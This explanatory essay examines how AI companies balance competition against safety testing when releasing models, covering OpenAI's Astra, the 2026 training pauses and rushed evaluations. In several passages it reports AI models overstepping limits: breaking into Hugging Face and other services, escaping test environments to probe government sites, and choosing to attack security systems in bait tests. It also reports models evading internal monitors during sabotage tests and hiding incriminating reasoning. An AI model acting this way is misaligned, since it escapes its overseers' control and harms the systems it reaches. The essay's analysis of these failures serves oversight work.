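# Competition and safety testing in AI companies' release decisions

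## How AI companies decide to release a model

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models and release new ones several times a year. Before each release, the company has to judge whether the model is good enough to win users from rival products and whether it is safe enough to release. The safety judgement covers whether someone could use the model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and whether the model might take harmful actions that nobody asked for. A model may outperform every competitor but fail a safety test, and a rival may release first while the company works on the problem.

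Since 2023, the leading developers have published safety frameworks, which partly describe how they handle the conflict between competition and safety testing. Each framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic adopted its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. The early frameworks were voluntary, but laws in California and the European Union now require large developers to have something similar. Companies and their critics disagree about how much these policies influence decisions when a launch date is near.

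### From pretraining to general release

Development starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code. A pretraining run can occupy a large computing cluster for months. Management can choose not to start a run or can end it early, but this is the stage when the company knows least about what the finished model will be able to do.

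The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Dangerous skills can appear at this stage, long before a launch. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. That summer, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after that incident and did not restart one large reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

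OpenAI can now also interrupt a run. Automated classifiers monitor the model's reasoning and tool use, and if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the run stops, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated that model, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and it offered early guidelines for that documentation.

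Employees usually get a model before customers do and use it on the company's own code and research, which is called internal deployment. For Astra, OpenAI set up a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" (*Safety overview*, 2026), which tests whether the model behaves as intended and can block staff from using it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those it has analysed publicly.

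Outsiders then get access in steps. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days. The company can stop between steps or permanently withhold some functions. Even after general release, it can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, unless it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), which it cannot take back.

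### The stage-gate process

Manufacturers have long divided product development into stages, with a decision after each. Robert Cooper, a Canadian researcher on new products, gave the method its usual name in his 1990 article *Stage-Gate Systems*. A team completes a stage, such as a preliminary study, a prototype or a customer trial, and brings the results to a gate, a review where senior managers approve, change, delay or stop the project. The managers judge the results against criteria the team knew beforehand, and a project that passes gets a plan and a budget for the next stage. Cooper wanted these managers to be senior enough to commit the money, because reviewers who cannot withhold resources have little power to stop a project. Later stages cost more, so firms save the most by stopping weak projects early, but they often fail to do so.

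Cooper distinguished criteria that a project must meet from criteria that it should meet. Managers answer each must-meet criterion with yes or no, and a single no is enough to reject the project. They score the should-meet criteria, such as market size or advantage over competing products, and add up the points, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Cooper's later checklists include compliance with the law and with health and safety policy among the must-meet criteria.

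If managers score an AI model's safety alongside other criteria, a large enough lead over rivals can outweigh a poor safety score and get an unsafe model released. A must-meet safety criterion prevents this because a model that fails it is not released, however large the lead would be.

AI development fits Cooper's scheme loosely. An AI company learns much of what a model can do by testing it after it is built, while a car maker knows roughly what a car will do beforehand. A model may also pass through several gates, because OpenAI treats a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as publishing the weights, as a new deployment to assess.

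### The performance gate and the safety gate

The performance gate is the judgement that a model is good enough to release. Companies base it on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with known answers), trials with users and comparisons with rivals' models. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's contains a criterion for it, and the public mostly learns the result from the scores in a launch announcement.

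The safety gate is the judgement that a model's risks are low enough, or its safeguards strong enough, to release it or keep developing it. Companies have written much more about this gate. It usually depends on capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known threat. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a broad goal.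 Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only "severe harm", which it defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy the Californian and European laws, has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026.

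To judge whether a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's testers try to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. They use a version that seldom refuses requests, run it at its strongest settings, and treat the result as a lower bound on its abilities. They start with automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance. If those leave doubt, experts may investigate by hand or run laboratory studies. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Results like these affect both the commercial and the safety decisions about a release, because a security firm would pay for a model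 that finds flaws this well, and the same skill put Astra over the Critical threshold.

A company can still release a model that exceeds a threshold if the safeguards are good enough. It may train the model to refuse certain requests, screen conversations with classifiers, watch accounts for signs of misuse, limit the most dangerous functions to vetted users, and guard the weights against theft. OpenAI tested Astra with requests written to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement did not include a minimum refusal rate that Astra had to reach.

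The company releases the model with a system card, which reports on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. These reports include unwelcome results. For example, OpenAI wrote in its summary of Astra's card that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

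OpenAI wrote its safety criterion as a must-meet, not a should-meet. It will not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and good benchmark scores cannot compensate for inadequate safeguards. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the framework hardly addresses how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is strong because the criterion has no stated pass mark, so whoever judges the safeguards also decides what counts as "sufficiently".

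Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to explain in periodic Risk Reports whether, and why, it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It still makes some firm promises, such as keeping its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now. But it presents its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them alone.

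### Who tests, who advises and who decides

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, and Constantin attributed this to a poor fit with the systems OpenAI now builds. In September, OpenAI still used the 2025 thresholds to assess Astra. Under the framework, staff run the tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report, and a Safeguards Report describes the protections and the remaining risk. Who these staff are is now disputed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

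Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that can recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the panel's members for one-year terms. Leadership makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. It may also decide without the panel, which cannot block decisions or, in OpenAI's wording, "filibuster". A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

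Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth version that year. Internal specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and colleagues, usually with some trusted outsiders, criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic needs explicit approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar dangers anyway.

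Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all of its public models, so most releases fall between reports. Each release comes with a system card, and if the new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company must also produce a separate risk analysis.

At both companies, the chief executive normally makes the final decision and is also responsible for the company's revenue. The companies differ more in who can change the criteria. OpenAI handles a proposed change to its framework the same way it handles a release, with the advisory group making a recommendation and leadership deciding. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Trust.

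### Hold, override and absorption

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, won't release a model until it refuses 95% of test requests for help making a pathogen. Its new model is better than any on the market and is due to launch in ten days, but it refuses only 88% of those requests.

In a hold, a company delays, restricts or cancels a release or a training run because a safety criterion is not met. Larkfield could do this by postponing the launch by five weeks, retraining the model and releasing it at 96%. In an override, a company goes ahead with a release although a criterion is unmet or its test is unfinished. Larkfield could launch on the planned day at 88% and promise a fix. In absorption, a company loosens or reinterprets a criterion, or makes it conditional, so that the release satisfies it. Larkfield could amend its rule to count a request as refused if the team that monitors accounts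 would probably have caught the user later. The score would then rise to 96%, and the model could launch on the planned day in full compliance with the amended rule.

The amendment might be sensible, since monitoring does stop some attackers and a company should change a test it learns was badly designed. An observer can't call the change absorption without knowing why Larkfield made it and whether the company already had the 88% figure at the time.

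Outsiders seldom know either. If Larkfield never announced a launch date, outsiders won't see the five-week delay, and anyone who hears of it may attribute it to disappointing performance. After an override, the company may report the 88% in the system card without mentioning the rule. Readers can detect absorption only by comparing one version of the policy with the next, and they can't detect it at all if the company keeps the old wording but interprets it more leniently.

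The real companies publish more than Larkfield might, but they mainly publish conclusions. OpenAI commits to disclosing its test results and reasoning for major releases, with redactions. It documents the advisory group's reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. Anthropic sends internal criticism of a Risk Report to its board and the Trust. It publishes the report itself, with a notice wherever it has removed something, and shows the full text to at least 200 employees.

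Astra shows how much room this leaves. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. With Astra, it paused part of the work and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 1 September, without having published a new version of the framework, it declared the model Critical and the safeguards sufficient. The several weeks of delay look like a hold. A critic could argue that "halt" had come to mean "pause in part", which would be absorption, or that no Critical standard existed for Astra to meet, which would make the release an override. OpenAI could reply that the safeguards it listed that day were the standard. Settling this would require knowing when OpenAI fixed those requirements and what the advisory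 group recommended. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote only that "we believe" the safeguards suffice, and named neither the group nor the person who decided.

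## The companies' case that safety tests do delay releases

OpenAI and Anthropic both say their safety criteria hold models back, and each can point to delays in 2026 that cost it money. When OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had accepted "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment", as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

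A delay's value as evidence for the companies' case depends on what caused it. If a criterion written in advance required the delay, the safety framework worked as the company had promised. If the company stopped work after a security incident, it may only have been repairing a failure, which most firms would do without any framework. A very short delay is also weak evidence of a company's priorities, because the company gives up little by waiting.

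### Astra

The events that delayed Astra began with the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which did not involve Astra. The OpenAI models responsible also broke into four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the stopped work item by item. Some of it resumed under new controls, and some needed changes first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by 30 July, Altman had said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training.

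Astra's own test results came a week later. On the night of 6 August, after several days of evaluations and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the model, and it announced this the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. It did so without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

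OpenAI moved Astra into isolated testing environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It halted work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. The company also extended its monitoring, which had focused on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and of every use of Astra with tools.

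On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were a significant number of smaller jobs that it had not yet moved to more secure systems, where it was moving safety and alignment research first. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

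OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The only running cost it quantified was the 20% for monitoring, which is added to the cost of the monitored inference (the computing used to run a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights), not to OpenAI's whole computing bill. Forlini reported that experts had told Fortune the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI probably lost more from delays to models it wanted to sell, but no public figure exists for that loss.

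It is less clear that the framework caused the two-week pause. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident". Altman was already talking about a training pause a week before the finding on Astra, so the pause probably began as a response to the incident, before any test had placed Astra near the Critical threshold. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underscored their urgency. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had been planning tighter controls and the incident made it install them sooner. But because the pause followed a break-in, it is weaker evidence of the framework's effect than the restrictions of 7 August, which OpenAI imposed because of a test result.

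The large reinforcement learning run restarted on 28 August, once OpenAI had put its new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back would have delayed those versions more than Astra itself.

Four days later, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. As part of its evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, which here were requests meant to trick the model into helping with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59%, so the share that got through fell by about four fifths. OpenAI also made Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

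Other tests looked at whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its models had been running in July and added a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol took that chance in 56% of the simulations and Astra in none, though Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In a further test, an automatic reviewer rejected something Astra had tried to do, and Astra never looked for a way round the reviewer.

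These results are good evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor in the situations OpenAI tested, but weaker evidence that it was safe enough. The refusal rate had no published minimum, and because Astra is better at hacking, each request that gets past its safeguards could do more damage than the same request to GPT-5.6 Sol. The bait test also recreates a failure OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI warned that the bait figures described behaviour under test conditions, with the cyber safeguards off, not normal use.

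Astra's release came with limits. OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers, and planned to widen access later for people defending computer systems through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a model with extra checks that the company expected to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". If a monitor flags a task, a ChatGPT user may have to review it before it continues, while a task running through the interface for outside developers stops. The checks can also interrupt work unrelated to security. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Those customers were among the most likely buyers of Astra's hacking skills, so the limits continued to cost OpenAI some business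 after the launch.

Twenty-five days passed between the 7 August announcement and the judgement that the safeguards sufficed, but this doesn't measure the delay, which depends on when OpenAI would otherwise have launched Astra. The company wrote only that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release "over the past several weeks". OpenAI may have spent some of those weeks on tests that any major launch needs, and it had also promised to let government agencies and safety organisations examine the model.

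A critic might find 25 days too short to build and check defences against a kind of model that nobody had released before, but OpenAI could answer that it was building on earlier work. It had launched its first model with High hacking abilities in February and had strengthened its defences with each launch since. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended the August pause on similar grounds. Axios reported her argument that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, not delaying for a fixed period. If Astra's safeguards were adequate on 1 September, waiting longer would have added nothing. Toner's argument depends on a bar that outsiders can recognise, though, and with Astra they mostly had to accept OpenAI's word that it had met one.

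OpenAI also slowed down at a commercially awkward time. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and on 14 August Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. OpenAI could not count on its closest rival to wait, which makes its decision more impressive than an industry-wide delay would have been. But it may also have had a commercial reason to pause, because losing researchers harms a company's products. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that more researchers would have followed without a pause, though he also thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort.

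### OpenAI's September pause

On Friday 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. This was the company's second halt in three months, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

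Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment the previous weekend. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed the training pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access.

This second pause makes the first look less successful. On 28 August OpenAI had judged its training systems secure enough to restart its largest run, and the new escape came about three weeks later. Kahn reported that the upgrades made after July had proved insufficient. Astra's good results in the bait tests offered no protection, because those tests measured how one model behaved and the weakness was in the environment around a research model. OpenAI can fairly reply that it found the problem and stopped within days, as a company that takes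 its new requirements seriously should. It had also said openly that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

An incident clearly prompted this hold, though the role of a written criterion is less clear. The framework requires strong safeguards during the development of a model with Critical abilities, and a model that reaches the internet without permission suggests that the safeguards are too weak. But OpenAI left the decision to restart to its own judgement. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and a company under pressure to catch up may become confident sooner.

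OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training its most advanced models, after tightening security and barring them from the internet, Reuters reported. It had announced the pause four weeks earlier, so the pause lasted no longer than that. Barring internet access is a more credible fix than a promise of closer monitoring, because it removes the access that Reuters said the research model had gained. But OpenAI imposed the bar only after two serious failures in one summer, and could have done so after the first.

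OpenAI kept launching products during the pause. The French site Le Recul, which checks AI companies' claims, reported in *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) that the company released another model with a Critical rating in cybersecurity four days after announcing the pause. The two decisions are consistent, since a finished model behind production safeguards presents different risks from an unfinished one in a research cluster, and OpenAI might reasonably have trusted only the finished one. Still, a company with several models in preparation can pause training for some weeks without missing a launch date. Customers would notice only months later, if at all, when a successor arrived late.

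### Anthropic's restricted and postponed models

In April 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to only some customers. A restricted release makes most customers wait, but the company loses less than it would by withholding the model from everyone, because the selected customers can use it immediately. Such a release counts as a hold only if a safety criterion prevented a general one. A company might also restrict a release because it is short of computing power or wants to try the model with a few large customers first. By August, both leading companies were releasing models to select partners first, and Axios counted this among their safety measures. How long such a hold lasts is also hard to determine, because a company can widen access gradually, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra's hacking functions.

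In August, Anthropic held that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. That position changed in September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit", but that he had become convinced in recent months that this was not enough. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, and he now wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

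On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had decided not to train its next generation of models until its security and alignment work met a stricter standard than it had so far reached. The company therefore delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei added that no safety or security incident had led to the decision.

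Anthropic's delay is unusual, and the opposite of absorption, because the company raised its standard first and then stopped when it fell short, whereas OpenAI's pauses in July and September both followed incidents. But Anthropic had not been bound by the new standard beforehand, and management could relax it as freely as it adopted it. Johnson reported that Amodei said the company might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", so the company is again judging its own progress. Anthropic has at least let outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, work inside the company with roughly the access of employees, so a few outsiders may be able to tell whether its security has improved.

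Johnson's article presented the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, but the passage in Amodei's essay is about pretraining, so the launch it postpones is probably months away. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back some launches because of the classifiers that screen conversations for misuse. Amodei wrote that "they were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", and that the pause would last until they improved.

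This hold comes closest of Anthropic's holds to what a safety gate should do. The company examined a safeguard, found it too weak for the models it was about to launch, and withheld those models from the general public. Amodei mentioned no incident and gave no end date. The words "we believe" suggest that the decision rested more on a judgement about what future models will need than on a pass mark fixed in advance. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Employees could use it only in limited ways while the company kept testing it and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

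Under the one rule in the essay with a definite number, Anthropic will not use any model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quoted the rule, which Anthropic is adopting "as an experiment" and as a first small step towards a longer waiting period that Amodei wants the law to impose. The rule limits one kind of internal deployment but does not delay a release, since Anthropic may still sell the model during those two weeks. It also applies whatever the safety tests find, which leaves less to argue about when it takes effect but makes it a poor example of a test stopping anything.

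Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks is half of a three-month gap, for example. Investors seem not to have minded the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading can't show what the delay will cost, and investors could have been reacting to other parts of the essay, but the rise counts against the idea that investors always punish a company for delaying a release.

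Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, but wrote that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes forced its decisions. The delays of 2026 fit that description better than they fit a company that always or never puts safety first.

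### How much a six-week delay achieves

A delay can be expensive for a company and still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, ran Anthropic's November delay through its model of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of the work. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought this a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one pretraining run and continued the rest of its research and development.

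The 14-day rule had a larger effect in the same model. Lifland calculated that if Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period of rapid acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. They explained that waiting has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

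Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reached a similarly low opinion of the rule without a detailed model. He assumed that once AI began improving itself, it would need six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level, an assumption he considered optimistic. Even if every 14-day wait delayed progress by its full length, six waits would add 84 days, or less than three months.

These figures are all rough. The figures from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and nobody has yet observed the kind of acceleration it simulates. But the basic reasoning still holds without exact numbers. A company that postpones one training run while its researchers keep working will lose much less than six weeks of progress.

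Anthropic said it wanted better protection for its weights and a better-aligned model before it began training, which is a narrower goal than slowing AI down. If it has both in January, the delay will have worked as a safety gate, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it. The estimate does weaken the claim that the delay is a heavy sacrifice. Anthropic may launch its next model about six weeks later than it could have, but if the forecasters are right, it has lost very little research progress.

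The companies have delayed training and limited releases when their own staff judged the risks too high, and in Astra's case a published threshold was part of the reason. They have not shown that they would do so when the judgement was close and delay would be expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Other former insiders doubt that the companies' judgement can withstand commercial pressure at all.

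## The case that competition overrides safety testing

Critics of the AI companies regard the holds of 2026 as exceptions. They argue that a company will usually release its model when a rival is about to launch, even if that means rushing or skipping part of the safety testing. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, spoke about this pressure in Copenhagen in 2026. He said the companies race "even when they're led by people with goodwill", because a company that doesn't do what the others do will disappear (CEOInterviews, *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*).

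A company that delays a release for another week of testing immediately loses customers to its rivals. The extra week might reveal a danger, but that danger may not exist, and most of the harm would have fallen on people outside the company. Testing time is also easy to cut. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no minimum, so managers can shorten the tests without changing a threshold or breaking a written rule.

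### From months to days

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after adopting its first safety framework. That July, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its new safety tests into one week to meet the launch date. According to the news site techyes, one employee complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the team that ran the tests told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but that the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

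If the team finished the tests and the model passed, the launch did not override testing. A party also proves little, because companies plan events in advance. But OpenAI set the date before it had the results, so a bad result in the last week would have forced executives to cancel a launch the whole company was expecting. The testers would have known this when they decided how hard to look for problems and how to report an ambiguous finding.

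In April 2025, the Financial Times published a broader account from eight people, some OpenAI employees and some outside testers, who said they now had "just days" for evaluations that had previously taken several months. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) relays their comparison with GPT-4, which testers had six months to examine before its release in 2023. Testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. For o3, OpenAI's upcoming reasoning model, some testers had less than a week. One of them called the change "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

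Some researchers also complained that OpenAI was no longer testing rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Borgmann's *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a summary of the newspaper's report, noted that testers often examined earlier versions of a model instead of the one customers would get. More training can change what a model can do, so a test of an early version may miss an ability that appears later. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the versions it tested were practically identical to the ones it released.

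OpenAI's main defence was that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". A few days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published the current version of its framework, which starts from automated tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that companies increasingly update models without retraining them from scratch, and that OpenAI wanted tests that could keep up with these updates. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the shorter tests, a spokesperson referred it to the new framework.

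The defence is reasonable for tests that a computer can score. A program can set a model thousands of hacking problems overnight, and extra months would add little. The comparison with GPT-4 also favours the critics, because GPT-4 was the first model of its kind and OpenAI had to invent many of the tests as it went along. But automation saves less time when experts have to probe a model by hand, or when researchers test whether it helps novices do better at laboratory work. The alleged weakness in biological testing is therefore more worrying than the shorter schedule.

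One outside tester described the time pressure on the record. METR, the research organisation that later worked inside Anthropic, said in its evaluation of o3 that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, with only simple software to help the model act as an agent. It thought that more effort might have drawn out stronger performance. A test that underestimates a model's abilities can place the model below a threshold it has crossed, so that the framework doesn't require the stronger safeguards.

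By 2026, OpenAI had at least one example of a short test working, since several days of evaluation had been enough to raise the alarm about Astra. But hacking is the area best suited to automated testing, so the Astra case is weak evidence that OpenAI can examine biological risks as quickly.

### Launches without a safety report

Several companies have launched a model before publishing its safety report. The dates for five models from 2024 and 2025 illustrate the delays.

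| Model | Company | Launch | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep Research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | No system card | – |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report, including safety evaluations, for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar promises to the G7 countries that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. When it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, it advertised the model as its most capable yet but published no report. A Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that the company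 had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer when they asked whether Google had given the model to the British or American government's testers. Google also described the first release as experimental, although the public could already use it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate system card, telling the news site TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published some results six weeks after the launch.

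None of these cases proves that a company skipped a test. Google and xAI both said that they had done the testing, and a company in a hurry might sensibly postpone writing up the results to leave time for the tests themselves. But Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies which cannot keep "even their most basic safety and transparency commitments" are clearly releasing models too quickly. His argument has some force because publishing a finished evaluation is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a launch, and a company that breaks the easier promise may well break the harder one. The evidence is still indirect, and it can't establish which company, if any, released a model it had not finished testing.

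The late reports made it harder for outsiders to check the safety testing. xAI published its results 42 days after releasing the model, and until then customers and governments had only an adviser's assurance that the tests had taken place. If the report had revealed a weak safeguard, people would have been using the model for six weeks before outsiders could object to it.

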